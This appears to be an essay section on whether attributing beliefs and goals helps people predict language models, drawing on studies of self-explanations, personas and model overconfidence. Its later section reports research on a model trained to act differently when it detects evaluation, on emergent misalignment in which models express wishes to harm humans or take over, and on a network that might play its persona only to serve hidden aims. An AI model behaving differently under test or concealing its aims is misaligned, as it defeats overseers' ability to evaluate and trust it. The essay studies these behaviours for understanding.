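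Llama-2 correctly worked out which position Claire was playing after several teammates had swapped places in a soccer match, then failed on an almost identical problem in which the players started in different positions. People who saw the correct answer became more confident that it would solve the other problem, as they reasonably would with a person. This shows a weakness of the intentional stance, since someone using it would expect an agent that can follow one set of swaps to follow another. The failure itself is out of date because today's models are far more capable. Someone could correct the prediction by attributing a narrower skill to Llama-2, but only after seeing it fail.

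What people attribute to a model also depends on how it is described to them, not only on its behaviour. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) asked people about 40 mental capacities that language models might have, and found that describing the models as companions changed their answers. Even experienced users see the models differently. In interviews with heavy users, *Beyond Tools* (2025) found that some thought of language models as average decision-makers. One of them, who considered his own social understanding below average, relied on the models for social decisions because he expected at least average advice.

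### Asking the model to explain itself

We can also ask people for their reasons. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether a language model's explanations let people correctly predict its answers to related questions. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

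Language models wrote ten related yes-or-no questions for each explanation, and crowd workers judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. When it implied one, GPT-4 gave that answer 81 to 84% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 77%. How convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers, with a correlation of about 0.01. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

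This experiment didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made that comparison with 28 people and GPT-4. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that didn't matter.

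Other studies find larger benefits, but with language models in place of people as the predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two facts. They measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation provided:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

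If accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, for example, the gain is 30%. Gains ranged from 11 to 37%. But 5 to 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

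Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. The gains fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain a little information that other models' explanations don't, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could also provide. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar result for reading questions. A Llama model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 percentage points and predictions of other models' answers by 18. Much of the improvement evidently came from clarifying the text rather than from revealing anything particular to Llama.

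These gains may not carry over to people. In the study with 28 participants, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, although each prediction was a yes or a no.

Models are also unreliable when they predict their own success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Several became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. A model's own account of what it can do is therefore somewhat informative, but probably too optimistic.

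### The network and the characters it plays

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that people who talk to a chatbot are mostly dealing with a character. A network that learns to predict all sorts of text has to predict what many different people would say, from politicians to the heroes of novels. Developers then train it further to refine one of these characters, or *personas*, called the Assistant. A person can predict what the chatbot will do by asking what this character would do.

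On this account, the beliefs and goals belong to the character. In one example, a network continued a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Readers can say what David wants even though he is fictional. Attributing goals to the Assistant in this sense requires only that the network represents a character as having them. Whether the network has goals of its own is a separate question.

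Marks and colleagues support their account with behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to train. For example, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Evidence from inside the networks also supports the account. For instance, some features are active when people in a text are sarcastic, and the Assistant becomes sarcastic when researchers strengthen them.

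If this account is right, someone can know the Assistant well and still know little about the network. The researchers are unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains a chatbot's behaviour. The network might only simulate the Assistant, or it might have its own aims and play the Assistant only to serve them. A person who watches the Assistant behave normally cannot tell which is true.

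A network's own tendencies can influence any character it plays. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds and compared each character's decisions with what the same model did without the persona. In about three quarters of the choices, the model's default was one the persona would accept. In the rest, the model was more cautious than the character. Someone who has read the book may therefore overestimate how far a ruthless character will go when a language model plays him.

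The Assistant isn't completely stable either. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that models can drift away from it when users write emotionally or ask them to reflect on themselves. Such inconsistency is also a problem for realists. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses whether mental states would belong to a model, to one running instance of it or to a persona, and treats inconsistent behaviour as a key objection to some of these answers. It is easier to attribute coherent beliefs to a persona that recurs with the same traits than to a network that can play almost any character.

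### Behaviour under test and after retraining

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can mislead even a careful observer. Hua and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints to its Python code only during evaluations. Type hints are notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects. The trained model did add them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. A person who had seen the model only in tests would expect type hints everywhere, and more tests would make her more confident in this wrong prediction.

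The intentional stance can easily describe this model as one that judges whether it is being evaluated and aims to add type hints if it is. Someone who knows both facts can predict its behaviour in and out of tests. These facts are hard to learn from its behaviour, because she would need to observe the model when it doesn't think it is being tested. A thought log could help, since it should include the model's judgement that it is being tested.

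Further training can also change a model's character in ways that would surprise people who know the model well. Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code.

According to the persona account, training a model to write insecure code makes a malicious character more likely, because someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is probably not a decent, competent assistant. The account also implies that the broader change in behavior should not occur if the user asks for insecure code, because writing it is then merely following instructions. Researchers have found that adding such requests to the training examples does prevent the change. This supports the account, but we can't always use it to predict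 which character will emerge. For example, a model trained to give wrong medical answers might become either malicious or sarcastic.

### Understanding or familiarity

The mother who expects a nut-free cake could make the same prediction about any sensible baker. As with the classifier that recognises animals, predictions are better evidence of understanding the chatbot when it does something a sensible person, or another chatbot, would not do.

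Familiarity also covers fewer situations than understanding does. A student who notices that a chatbot always praises her essays can expect from familiarity alone that it will praise more of them. If she concludes that it aims to please her, she can also predict that it will back down when she disputes a correct sum. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's test, she has some understanding if such inferences about new situations turn out right. If the chatbot sticks to the correct sum, she has to attribute a narrower aim to it, and if she has to keep narrowing the aim, her attributions will only list what she has seen.

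This kind of understanding is functional, not mechanistic. Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict a system better, but he argues that beliefs and goals let people see reasons and general patterns they would miss in the algorithm. A person's understanding covers the whole model only if the beliefs and goals they attribute to it also hold in unfamiliar situations, including ones where the model is under pressure or detects a test.

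The experiments don't show how often users achieve this. Vafa's participants saw a single answer before revising an estimate, and participants in the studies of explanations read one explanation at a time, so they had no chance to get to know the model's character. A better test would give two groups the same few hundred answers from one model and ask only one group to write down the model's beliefs and goals. Both groups would then predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If the group that wrote them down predicted no better than the other, attributing beliefs and goals to the model would have added nothing to familiarity with its answers.
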